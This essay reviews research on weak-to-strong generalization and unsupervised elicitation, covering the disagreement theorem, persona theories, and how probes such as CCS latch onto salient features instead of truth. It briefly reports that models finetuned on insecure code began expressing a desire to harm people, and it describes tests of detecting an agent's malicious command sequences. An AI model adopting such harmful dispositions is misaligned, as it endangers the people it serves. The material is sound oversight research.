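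| ViT-B/8 (larger) | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

Both students clearly beat their supervisor, and the larger one gained more in absolute terms. They can't have done so by predicting what people say about pictures, because they had never encountered anything people said. This is the best evidence from 2023 that weak labels can draw out latent knowledge.

This knowledge is modest, though. DINO probably learned that certain pictures belong together, and AlexNet's labels then supplied the names. If AlexNet mislabels a few beagles, a probe can correct the mistakes because those pictures resemble the other beagles. The experiment has nothing like a popular misconception, where human opinion would pull the student away from the truth. The researchers also used plain training on the weak labels, so the result doesn't test the confidence loss.

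*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the gain depends on pretraining for language models. The study used hundreds of checkpoints (copies saved at intervals during pretraining) from two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo. Students from early checkpoints failed to surpass their supervisors. The ability to do so appeared later, in a fairly sharp transition, and was stronger in models that represented high-level concepts more linearly.

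They also analyse a simplified mathematical model of the process. A student that starts from random weights fails even with correct labels, because its starting point contains almost no information about the task. Pretraining can put the student close enough to the right solution for weak labels to pull it closer, until the supervisor's systematic errors stop the improvement. This only works if the dominant concept in the pretraining data is sufficiently aligned with the correct answer, which the analysis assumes.

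The same is true of the proof in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which concerns small two-layer networks. The student starts with a small group of directions in its input that contains the right one, and training on weak labels picks that one out. The number of examples needed depends on the size of this group instead of the size of the whole input. It grows roughly as the group's dimension to the power 1.5, which is 1,000 for a group of 100 dimensions, whether the input has 1,000 dimensions or a million. This is elicitation in a precise sense, but the proof assumes the student's prior knowledge of the task.

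### The disagreement theorem

Charikar and colleagues proved a result that seems to give the view a mathematical basis. Under certain conditions, a student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it disagrees with it:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor

The theorem applies to tasks where the answer is a number, such as an essay's score. Both errors and the disagreement are average squared differences. The student keeps its pretrained representation fixed and learns only a simple function on top of it, such as a weighted sum of its features. Training selects the function whose outputs are closest to the weak labels.

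Suppose two copies of the same essay both deserve a score of 4, but one is untidily formatted. The supervisor gives the neat copy 5 and the untidy one 2. The student's representation leaves out formatting, so the student has to give both copies the same score, and the closest it can get to the labels is 3.5 for each.

- The supervisor's error is (1² + 2²) / 2 = 2.5.
- The disagreement is (1.5² + 1.5²) / 2 = 2.25.
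- The student's error is (0.5² + 0.5²) / 2 = 0.25, which is exactly 2.5 − 2.25.

The reason is geometric. Each pair of scores can be plotted as a point, with the supervisor at (5, 2) and the correct scores at (4, 4). The student is limited to the diagonal line where both scores are equal, and it moves to the point on that line nearest the supervisor, (3.5, 3.5). The correct scores are also on that line, and the shortest path from a point to a line meets it at a right angle, so the supervisor, the student and the correct scores form a right triangle. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the correct scores is the sum of the other two squared distances.

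The argument also works when the student can reach a convex region instead of a line. A region is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its points. The angle at the student is then at least 90 degrees, so the improvement is at least as large as the disagreement.

This view depends mainly on the assumption that the student's representation can express the correct answer. The example meets this assumption because the correct scores, (4, 4), lie on the diagonal. If formatting did count and the correct scores were 5 and 2, the supervisor would be perfect but the student would still give 3.5 twice, so the whole disagreement of 2.25 would be the student's error. Charikar and colleagues saw this when they swapped the roles and had a model with a good representation supervise one with a poor representation. The disagreement then matched the accuracy that the student lost.

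The theorem therefore assumes something close to what the view needs to establish, that the correct answer is somewhere in the student. The proof uses only one fact about the correct answer, that the student can express it, so the same inequality holds for every other answer the student can express. In the example, the student's scores are closer than the supervisor's to both (4, 4) and (1, 1), by 2.25 in each case. If a student can express the typical human answer, the theorem also guarantees that training on weak labels brings it closer to that answer than the supervisor is.

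There is a further catch. The guaranteed gain comes entirely from labels that the student is unable to fit. If its representation registered formatting, the student could copy the scores of 5 and 2 exactly, and the theorem would guarantee an improvement of zero. Somerstep and colleagues analyse a case of this kind, in which the student can express its supervisor's mistakes. They describe training as a compromise between the weak labels and the original model, where η (eta) sets how strongly the original model pulls the student back:

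student's error ≥ (1 / (1 + η))² · supervisor's squared bias + (η / (1 + η))² · original model's squared bias

A bias here is a systematic distance from the desired answers. When η is 1, the student keeps at least a quarter of each squared bias, and no value of η removes both. Somerstep and colleagues also prove that the weak labels can be improved if the desired answers are a blend of things the student can already produce, so they refine the labels before training on them. They too think the student has the knowledge, but they doubt that plain finetuning elicits it.

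The disagreement theorem has held up fairly well on the tasks it was made for. Charikar and colleagues tested it on artificial data, properties of molecules, essay scores and French reviews of public services, and the gain was usually close to the disagreement. On a small dataset about how well molecules dissolve, however, subtracting the disagreement from the supervisor's error sometimes gave a negative number. A squared error can't be negative, so the conditions of the exact theorem didn't hold there.

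### Whether the theorem covers the confidence loss

The theorem concerns numerical answers and squared error, and it assumes that the student minimises only its distance from the weak labels, so it doesn't cover the confidence loss. Charikar and colleagues expect a similar principle to hold for classification, but they think it would need extra terms in the training objective, and they cite the effect of the confidence loss as support.

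The guarantee depends on the student going to the nearest point it can reach, and a student that trains partly on its own answers may end up somewhere else. If the student in the essay example had started out giving both copies a 1 and kept that answer, its disagreement with the supervisor would be (4² + 1²) / 2 = 8.5, yet its error would be 9, compared with the supervisor's 2.5. Disagreement guarantees an improvement when it comes from the student's inability to fit the labels, but if it comes from the student's own prior answers, it helps only when those answers are good.

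Later theorems only partly close the gap. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification, but only for a student that minimises a reversed version of the usual loss. Yao and colleagues (2025) independently proved much the same result in their work on reverse cross-entropy. Both proofs still assume the student can express the correct answer, and neither includes a confidence term.

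Xu and colleagues drop that assumption, and their inequality holds however the student was trained, so in principle it applies to the confidence loss. Dropping it adds an error term that can cancel the gain. The term vanishes if the student's predictions match the average of all the supervisors that could have produced that student. Nobody has shown that the confidence loss brings a student near this average. A student that reached it would improve by averaging out the quirks of its particular supervisor, and it could do this without having known the answers beforehand.

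## The view that the student falls back on what people usually say

Pretraining rewards a base model for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. A student that rejects a weak label may go back to predicting what people would write and give the typical human answer, which is correct for most benchmark questions.

The argument runs as follows:

1. A base model has learned to predict human text, so its default answer is a prediction of what a person would write.
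2. The supervisors in the 2023 experiments were small models, and nobody had trained the students to predict what small models would answer.
3. A student that overrides one of these labels has therefore escaped supervisor imitation. It may still be imitating people, as it did throughout pretraining.
4. When the supervisors are themselves people, the same fallback corrects the slips of individual labellers but restores the errors that most people share.

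This doesn't prove that students give the typical human answer. But if they did, we would expect much the same overrides on ordinary benchmarks.

### What a base model answers by default

The most likely continuation of a text depends heavily on its wording. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines asking a language model what happens if you break a mirror. The model answers that you get seven years of bad luck. If it is then asked whether broken mirrors really bring bad luck, it might well answer that this is a superstition. Both are good predictions, because people who write the first question often repeat the saying afterward, while people who write the second usually debunk it.

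So the typical human answer varies with the question and its setting, even within one topic. Many of the yes-or-no questions in the 2023 benchmarks ask whether a proposed answer is correct. In human text, such questions appear in quizzes, exams and fact-checks, where the answers are probably more accurate than in casual conversation. A student that only predicted human text could therefore still reject some popular misconceptions.

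Training on labels may not change this. According to the essay, a model trained on answers marked right or wrong might learn to give whatever answer would get the most votes on Quora, a question-and-answer website. On ordinary questions, this rule fits even weak labels about as well as telling the truth does, as long as the supervisor's errors are unrelated to popular opinion.

The confidence loss then strengthens whichever answer the student has settled on. A commenter on a forum post about the work by Burns and colleagues compared the loss to a pupil who thinks he understands what the teacher means and settles on the closest idea he is already sure of. For a model pretrained on human text, that idea might be "true" or "what people say is true".

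### When the labellers are people

Suppose a nurse labels 1,000 medical claims true or false. Most people would get 950 of them right and the other 50 wrong. The nurse makes careless mistakes on 100 of the 950 but correctly labels 40 of the 50. After training on these labels, a student gives the typical human answer for every claim.

| | Nurse's correct labels | Student's correct answers |
|---|---|---|
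| 950 claims that most people get right | 850 | 950 |
| 50 claims that most people get wrong | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 890 | 950 |

If a student trained on correct labels would get 990 right, the PGR is (950 − 890) / (990 − 890) = 0.6, which looks like a good result. The student has corrected all 100 careless mistakes, but it has also overridden the 40 labels where the nurse knew something most people don't. A real student would probably override such labels only some of the time, so the damage would be smaller, but the PGR still wouldn't show it.

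On the remaining 10 claims, the nurse shares the misconception, so the label matches the typical human answer and both terms of the confidence loss push the student towards the wrong answer. The same could happen when people rate chatbot replies. Another reader of the forum post pointed out that raters may give higher scores to flattering replies, even though flattery doesn't make a reply any better. A student that predicts human judgements would also score those replies highly.

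### Two differences from supervising a superhuman model

Burns and colleagues concede that their experiments differ from human supervision of a superhuman model in two important ways, both of which may make the results look too good.

Burns and colleagues describe a problem they call pretraining leakage. The students had probably already seen many of the tasks in human text, such as the simple science questions in SciQ, and could answer them by predicting what people wrote. A superhuman model's most valuable knowledge would be what nobody had written down, and Burns and colleagues expect such knowledge to be harder to elicit. They also conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than finetuning, but left this for future work. Their experiment with AlexNet and DINO avoids leakage, though only for images.

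The second difference is imitation saliency, or how prominently the student represents its supervisor's behaviour. It was probably low for the 2023 students and will probably be high for future models with human supervisors. Those models might learn to predict the labellers' answers and so perform only at human level, without using their other knowledge.

Because of leakage, the 2023 students could easily give the typical human answer, but low imitation saliency made it hard for them to give the supervisor's. With human supervisors, these two answers would often be the same, so a student that was good at predicting people would also be good at predicting the supervisor's labels and would be less likely to override them. Even small-model supervisors may become easier to imitate as language models write more of the text on the internet.

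As one check, Burns and colleagues suggest having third-grade pupils label data for the strongest available models and seeing whether the results look similar. The pupils would be weak supervisors, but they would make human mistakes.

### Making the supervisor easy to copy

In one test, Burns and colleagues revealed the supervisor's answer in every prompt, so the student could match every label just by copying one word. Average PGR fell almost to zero, to 0.002 with plain training and 0.046 with the confidence loss.

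The students had the same pretraining as before, so they had the same knowledge and were just as good at predicting human text. Neither helped much once the labels became trivial to predict. The overrides in the main experiments therefore depended partly on how hard it was to copy the supervisor. This is equally a problem for those who expect students to fall back on the truth by default and those who expect them to fall back on common opinion.

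But copying a word from a prompt is much easier than predicting what a person would say. The results with the confidence loss also varied widely between tasks, with an uncertainty of 0.108 around the average.

In a less extreme test, Burns and colleagues changed which labels were wrong but kept the number of wrong labels the same. They started from the correct labels and flipped enough of them to match the accuracy of a real weak supervisor. The flipped labels were one of the following:

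- random examples
- the longest examples
- the shortest examples
- the examples on which a strong model trained on correct labels was least confident
- the examples on which that strong model was most confidently correct

PGR differed greatly between these sets, although their labels were equally accurate. Students learned errors on the longest examples much faster than they learned a real weak supervisor's errors. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

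Students that learned a rule such as "the label is wrong if the example is long" were copying their supervisor, not repeating what people usually say. The experiment shows that easily learned errors can replace a student's better answers, but it is only indirect evidence about imitation of people, because none of the label sets contained errors that people typically make. If students pick up systematic errors this readily from their labels, they would probably pick up common human errors even faster, since pretraining has already taught them many of these.

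### Imitating a particular kind of writer

Human text comes from many writers, some much more reliable than others, rather than from the single average person assumed so far. To predict text well, a model has to infer what kind of writer it is continuing. For example, a sentence about vaccine safety continues differently on a health agency's website than on a conspiracy site. Joshi, Rando and colleagues propose in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) that models group writers with similar features into personas, one of which is truthful. On their account, when the context suggests a truthful writer, the model answers as that writer would, even if most people would answer differently.

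Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show why predicting text would reward a model for keeping track of reliability. In their artificial text, each passage states two facts. With probability ρ (rho), both are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the facts can check the first one and use the result to predict the second. If there are very many possible wrong answers, this lowers its average loss on the second fact by

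H(ρ) = −ρ · log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) · log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. This is 1 bit when half of the passages are correct and about 0.72 bits when 80 percent are.

The effect in real text is probably smaller. In a collection of news articles, annotators marked only about 2 percent of the events mentioned as certainly false. These false events did cluster, since two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would have been if the false ones were scattered at random.

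In this artificial text, the "correct" fact is the one that appears most often in training. A model could therefore learn to tell reliable passages from unreliable ones without any standard of truth beyond what people usually write.

Joshi and colleagues tested their hypothesis on Alpaca, a small chat model. They trained it on true answers to some of the questions in TruthfulQA and then tested it on 164 others about unrelated facts. An automatic judge rated 39 percent of its answers truthful before this training and 74 percent after it. Training on false answers lowered the figure to 10 percent, and training on the same number of ordinary trivia questions didn't raise it. Training on a fifth of the TruthfulQA questions worked about as well as training on four fifths, which suggests that the training mostly changed which persona the model adopted and taught it few new facts.

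This evidence has some weaknesses. Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so a model can improve by learning to answer "no". On a separate set of misconceptions, human ratings rose only from 54 to 59 percent, well within the margin of error. The labels were also correct, so the experiment doesn't show which persona a student would adopt if many of its labels were wrong.

In a second experiment, on how a model might switch between personas, Joshi and colleagues trained a very small model from scratch on equations by invented writers. Each arithmetic symbol had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction, and reliable writers nearly always used the true one. Just before the model answered an equation, probes could read the true result from its activations in 92 to 100 percent of cases and the false result in 79 to 96 percent, compared with 24 to 48 percent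 for the result of an unrelated operation. The model seems to have computed both answers and then picked one according to the writer.

If large models work like this, there is much less difference between falling back on knowledge and falling back on human text. A student could hold the true answer internally and give it because a careful expert would write it. The two views would still predict different answers to questions that no writer has answered correctly. Joshi and colleagues say that, if their hypothesis is right, a model could not extend its truthfulness to subjects on which its training data contains no true statements.

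### Which writer the labels suggest

The persona account can explain how weak labels affect a student. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (2026) describes post-training as refining a character the model can already simulate. On this account, a base model has a probability distribution over characters, and each training example raises the probability of the characters that would have given that answer.

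This example uses the same 1,000 medical claims and has the student choose between an expert who is always right and a typical writer who always gives the typical human answer. The table shows, for three labellers, how many labels match each writer's answers.

| Labeller | Labels that match the expert | Labels that match the typical writer |
|---|---|---|
| A small model that is right 70 percent of the time on both kinds of claim | 700 | 680 |
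| The nurse | 890 | 860 |
| A person as careless as the nurse, but who shares 40 of the 50 misconceptions | 860 | 890 |

The two writers disagree only about the 50 misconceptions, so the other 950 labels can't favour either. The labels fit the expert better if the labeller gets more than half of the misconceptions right, and the typical writer better if the labeller gets more than half wrong. If a benchmark contains no misconceptions, the labels don't distinguish the two, and the student's choice depends on its pretraining.

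In principle, a small difference is enough. An ideal reasoner who expected each label to match the writer's answer 70 percent of the time would multiply the odds in favour of the expert by 0.7/0.3 for each extra match. The small model's labels match the expert 20 more times, which multiplies the odds by more than 20 million. Brief finetuning is probably far less sensitive to the difference. Still, the calculation shows that a model can imitate people without repeating common misconceptions, provided that the labels favour people who don't hold them.

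Some evidence suggests that finetuning shifts models between characters. *The persona selection model* cites experiments in which Betley and colleagues trained models on narrow tasks and found much broader changes. A model trained to write insecure code began expressing a desire to harm people. Another, trained to use archaic names for birds, answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century and said the United States had 38 states. The finetuning did not cover the number of states, so the model's answer to a factual question seems to have followed from the kind of writer it was imitating.

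One commenter on *The persona selection model* objects that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as easily. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so the theory would also have fitted if the first model had remained harmless. The reply was that the insecure code in the experiment looked deliberate. The commenter disputed this but admitted that the result with the birds was harder to explain away. Evidence from inside the models is less open to this objection. Wang and colleagues found a feature in GPT-4o that became more active after training of this kind and could increase or suppress the harmful behaviour. It also responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining text.

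However, giving a model a new character may do little to change what it believes. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, finetuned Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model, on 300 answers in the voice of each of several historical figures. They used a truth probe to score false claims that each figure would have believed, such as that an invisible "aether" carries light. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, the finetuning raised these claims' scores by only 0.05. When challenged, the model maintained the claims just 14 percent of the time. Training that made a model broadly malicious had a larger effect, raising the scores of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28.

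So ordinary finetuning can change whose answers a model gives without much changing what the model represents as true. This suggests that a student may have something to fall back on besides its current persona. But what it falls back on could still be common opinion, because most modern text also denies that the aether exists. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may respond to how likely a statement is to appear in text.

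### Knowledge that no text contained

The argument begins with a base model, but developers now train most models much further before releasing them. Part of this is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on such training, explains that for some tasks a program can calculate the reward, for example by checking whether a mathematical answer matches the correct one or whether code passes its tests. This reward doesn't depend on what people usually say, so a common mistake earns no reward.

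Reinforcement learning can produce knowledge that isn't in any human text. Networks that started from random weights and saw no human games have learned to play chess, shogi and Go better than any person. A language model trained in a similar way on mathematics or programming could reject a weak label because of something it learned from that training rather than from human text.

Researchers disagree about how much language models learn in this way. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes two views and argues for the second. The first is that training only brings out abilities from pretraining, because a model that never produces a correct solution never earns a reward. The second is that a model can improve at simple steps and combine them into solutions that it couldn't reach before. For example, a model that gets each step of a five-step problem right half of the time will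 solve the whole problem in about 3 percent of attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 95 percent, it will solve the problem in about 77 percent.

The experimental evidence is also divided. *The persona selection model* cites one study in which language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

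This dispute matters less than it might seem for the question of what a student falls back on. Suppose a base model gives a common wrong answer in 60 of 100 attempts and the correct answer in one. Even if reinforcement learning taught the model nothing new, it could make the correct answer the model's default in place of the typical human answer.

The more serious limit is that a program must be able to check the answer. *What Broke & Why* notes that this is mostly impossible for open-ended helpfulness, where developers instead use a reward model trained on human preferences or labels. This brings back human judgement and any errors that people share. Weak-to-strong training is also meant for tasks where nobody can reliably check the answers, so reinforcement learning on checkable tasks adds the most knowledge where weak labels are least needed. It could still help elsewhere if learning to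 be correct in mathematics also made a model less inclined to repeat common opinion on other subjects.

Heavier reinforcement learning might also make the persona account less accurate. Anthropic notes that the scale of this training already increased substantially during 2025, and is unsure whether models will remain so much like human characters if it keeps growing. One commenter on the full post expects the training to gradually distort the character a model starts with, until the model no longer resembles anyone in the pretraining text.

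The students in the 2023 experiments were base models that had not gone through such training, so none of this changes how we should read those results. A later student that had gone through it might still not use what it had learned. Burns and colleagues suspect that abilities a model gains through reinforcement learning may be harder to elicit with weak labels than abilities it could have observed in human text.

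## The view that the student falls back on whatever stands out most

Besides truth and common opinion, a language model's activations represent many other properties of a text, such as its length, tone, topic and political leaning. A student could use any of these to sort statements confidently into two groups. On the third view, a training term that rewards confidence or consistency doesn't favour truth over the other properties, so the student settles on the most salient feature that fits.

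If truth is the feature that stands out most on a task, the student will answer truthfully, but the same training could make it sort by political leaning on another task.

Most of the evidence comes from unsupervised elicitation, which gets answers out of a model by training or probing it without labels. Like the auxiliary confidence loss, these methods reward a model or probe for settling on definite answers of its own. But none of them is identical to that loss, so the evidence applies to it only in part.

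### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) in 2022 as a way to find out what a model knows without giving it any answers. They reasoned that knowledge should obey the laws of probability, so a model that is 90 percent sure that cats are mammals should be 10 percent sure that they aren't. They expected few other features inside a model to behave this way.

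CCS turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Researchers record the model's activations on both. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word, so they subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Then they train a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true. The loss for one question is

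loss = (p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

where p₊ is the probe's probability for the "Yes" text and p₋ its probability for the "No" text. The first term rewards consistency, because it is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second rewards confidence, because it is zero only when one of the probabilities is zero. Without it, the probe could answer 0.5 to everything and be perfectly consistent.

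| p₊ | p₋ | Consistency term | Confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 |

The last row has the same loss as the first, even though it amounts to answering that cats aren't mammals. So researchers can't use the loss to tell which of the probe's two groups contains the true statements. When they test CCS, they use the correct answers to pick the direction that gives more than 50 percent accuracy.

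### Why almost any feature can pass

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that this loss doesn't single out knowledge. A probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. It gives the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text a probability of 0 when the property holds, and does the reverse when it doesn't, so both terms are zero for every question. A probe that tracks even letter counts correctly answers yes to "Are cats mammals?", which has 14 letters, but wrongly answers yes to "Are cats birds?", which has 12.

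A second theorem covers real probes, which give probabilities between 0 and 1. If a probe gives 0.9 and 0.1 to the two texts of a pair, subtracting each number from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.9, which reverses the probe's answer but leaves the loss unchanged. For pairs whose probabilities don't add up to 1, this requires a slightly corrected confidence term that treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. Researchers could reverse the answers to any selection of questions in this way. With 1,000 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible selections, and the resulting probes all have the same loss.

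The theorems show that such probes exist, but training may never find them. For example, a linear probe may be unable to read the number of letters from the activations. The inductive bias of training determines which probe it finds, and Farquhar and colleagues see no theoretical reason why that bias should favour knowledge.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues used three language models to see which features the probes find in practice. The models were Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5 (11 billion), and a version of T5 trained further to follow instructions. Besides CCS, they tried two standard methods for finding structure in unlabelled data. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the activations vary most, and k-means sorts the activations into clusters.

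One task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. With Chinchilla, all three methods did well on ordinary prompts. The researchers then added a random word, either "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, no better than guessing, and PCA and k-means instead separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". Many of the 50 CCS probes also did this perfectly while others didn't, although the probes differed only in their random starting weights.

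The activations still contained the reviews' sentiment. It showed up in plots of the main directions of variation, though less prominently than the random word, and a probe trained on correct labels could detect it.

These plots also give a rough measure of salience that doesn't depend on what CCS finds. On another task, choosing the topic of a text, the correct choice was Chinchilla's main direction of variation and the random word came second. K-means did well at finding the correct choice, while CCS sometimes found the correct choice and sometimes the random word. PCA also did well, but this was guaranteed because it answers according to the main direction.

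Real datasets are unlikely to have the word "banana" added at random, so the next experiment used a character's opinion instead. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and after each review it gave her opinion of the review, randomly chosen as positive or negative. All three methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this with Chinchilla and the original T5. With the model trained to follow instructions, one mention was not enough, but repeating her opinion five times usually was.

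These probes may not have tracked what Alice believed. Farquhar and colleagues point out that her opinion and the proposed answer were each either "positive" or "negative", so a feature that only detected whether the two words matched would have given the same results.

A subtler version had weaker effects. In its examples, Alice is an anti-capitalist who deliberately gives the wrong topic whenever a text is about a company. The model then had to classify a new text that she hadn't yet answered. With Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers about companies, while PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic. With the instruction-trained T5, the methods were accurate whether or not the prompt mentioned her politics.

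Consistency seems to have contributed little to any of these results. PCA doesn't use it, yet its predictions matched those of CCS more often than the predictions of two independent methods with the same accuracy would. Farquhar and colleagues also cite Emmons's calculation, based on the original CCS results, that PCA was 97 to 98 percent as effective as CCS.

Even an ordinary change of wording could alter what the methods found. On *TruthfulQA*, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, they found better answers in Chinchilla's activations when the prompt began with an instruction to take each question literally and avoid common myths. The instruction adds no facts, so it probably helped by making truth more prominent. On the persona account, it would instead be a cue that a careful writer is answering.

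In 2022, Burns suggested that a model would have only a few features that behave like truth under consistency checks, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features, because representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text.

### Features that real data contain

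In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested more methods on more realistic data. They used Llama 3.1 base models with 8 or 70 billion parameters, which had to judge each statement without first reasoning in writing.

| Method | How it judges a statement | Correct labels it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | Compares the probabilities of "true" and "false" as the next word | None |
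| Bootstrapped prompting | Does the same after showing the model examples that it labelled itself, over several rounds | None |
| CCS or PCA probe | Reads the activations on a contrast pair | None |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Reads the activations with a probe trained on an easy task | Which of two numbers is larger |
| Combined probe | Adds the CCS loss on the hard task to ordinary training on the easy one | The same easy labels |
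| Ensemble | Adds up the scores of 128 or 256 random or PCA probes | None, or the easy labels |

Bootstrapped prompting is the most similar to the confidence loss, because the model's own answers serve as labels that guide its later ones. The researchers also used random probes and random labels as a lower bound, and methods with full access to correct labels as an upper bound.

In the first set of tests, the 8-billion-parameter model compared two solutions to a school maths problem, one of them correct. The researchers gave one solution, chosen at random, an extra feature:

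- In the agreement version, the prompt said that a professor had given the same answer as that solution. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy.
- In the punctuation version, that solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy.
- In the tense version, that solution was in the past or future tense. Most methods stayed within 2 points.

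Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement hurt most because it stands out most among these features, but the result also fits other views of what a model falls back on. A professor's answer is normally good evidence, so a model uncertain about the arithmetic might reasonably rely on it. A model that predicted what people would say might also give the professor's answer.

Their next test used statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, each labeled for accuracy and political leaning. The two labels were uncorrelated. Every method mostly tracked political leaning when the prompt was about whether a statement was left-wing. When the prompt was about whether the statement was factually correct, every method except the ensembles of PCA probes still matched political leaning better than accuracy.

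Something similar happened with comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the answers from every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. Common opinion is a poor explanation for this, since people don't generally think rude comments are sexually explicit.

Canavan and colleagues conclude that political leaning and toxicity are probably more salient than the features the prompts asked for, but they infer this from the methods' answers and don't measure salience separately. A small model may instead know too little to check politicians' claims, which could explain the result for the political statements. The ensembles' success suggests that the activations contained at least some information about accuracy, but that information may have been weak because the model knew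 too little.

### Unbalanced data

Many uses of elicitation search for something rare, such as malicious code among mostly harmless code. CCS should have trouble with this because it subtracts the average of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. Suppose that, ignoring the effect of the final "Yes" or "No", true texts measure +1 along some direction in the activations and false texts −1. If half of the claims are correct, the "Yes" texts average 0, and subtracting the average changes nothing. If every claim is incorrect, all the "Yes" texts measure −1 and all the "No" texts +1. Subtracting each group's average then leaves every text at 0, so the difference between true and false disappears.

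The results only partly fit this argument. Canavan and colleagues found that CCS and PCA probes did much worse when trained only on correct maths solutions than when trained on balanced data. Probes trained only on incorrect solutions did as well as those trained on balanced data, or better, although the argument applies equally to both cases.

They also used sequences of ten computer commands that an AI agent, GPT-4o mini, had mostly written while carrying out a task. In the malicious sequences, the agent also downloaded and ran a dummy malware file. The researchers measured AUROC, which is how often a method ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

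When 99 or 100 percent of the training sequences were safe, the only method to score above 0.75 was the easy-to-hard probe on the 70-billion-parameter model, which reached 0.87. The probe was trained only on number comparisons, so the imbalance couldn't affect it. On the smaller model it scored 0.67, while CCS with balanced data scored 0.75. Scores were often low even with balanced data. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post on the work, attributes this to salient features such as length.

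The auxiliary confidence loss has a related weakness, since its forced even split would push half of a batch of safe sequences towards "malicious".

### Questions without a definite answer

Ideally, a method would be confident only where the model has good grounds for an answer. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political claims about what ought to be done, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores and political claims scores in between. The researchers compared the spread of the two sets of scores:

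relative confidence = ½ · variance of the maths scores / variance of all the scores

Relative confidence here gives the two kinds of statement equal weight. It is 50 percent if the maths and political scores have the same average and the same spread, and 80 percent if the maths scores have four times the variance of the political ones. With the 70-billion-parameter model, some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths, but every method without full labels had a relative confidence below 60 percent, meaning it was about as confident on questions of political value as on arithmetic.

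In two of the failures, the method picked up a distinction other than correctness. CCS learned to separate maths from politics, which is a very prominent difference in a mixture of the two. According to the blog post, bootstrapped prompting marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. It used the model's earlier verdicts as examples, so a slight leaning could grow into a rule.

The confidence loss could do something similar, because it rounds even a slight preference to a firm yes or no. Nobody has tested it on this dataset.

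### Combining probes and adding easy labels

The ensembles were based on the idea that truth may be among the few hundred most salient features even if it isn't the most salient one. One version goes through the probes in turn, keeps each one that agrees with the running total on more than half of the examples, and reverses the others. Another version weights the probes by their AUROC on the easy number comparisons, so a probe that scores 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one that scores 0.5. A probe for political leaning should get little weight, since the number comparisons don't differ in political leaning.

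These methods helped on only some tasks. Ensembles of PCA probes avoided confusing accuracy with political leaning, but they confused explicitness with toxicity. Adding easy labels to CCS did not reliably fix the problem either. Canavan and colleagues also tried a method by Laurito and colleagues that sorts the activations into clusters and normalises each cluster separately to reduce the influence of distracting features. It made no appreciable difference when the prompt contained a professor's answer.

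### A preference for poems about the sun

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, devised internal coherence maximization (ICM), which has a model label a dataset by itself and can then train the model on those labels. It searches for labels that fit together well:

score = weight × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

To calculate mutual predictability, the researchers take each example in turn, show the model all the others with their labels, and find the probability it gives to the missing label. They then add up the logarithms of these probabilities. The search typically starts with eight random labels, then adds or revises labels one at a time and repairs contradictions, such as poem A being labelled better than poem B and B better than A. It keeps changes that raise the score and, especially early on, some that lower it.

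ICM did well on several ordinary benchmarks, but Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which they expected it to fail. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate pairs of poems, kept only the pairs in which exactly one poem contained the word "sun", and counted that poem as the better one. They told the 70-billion-parameter Llama model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

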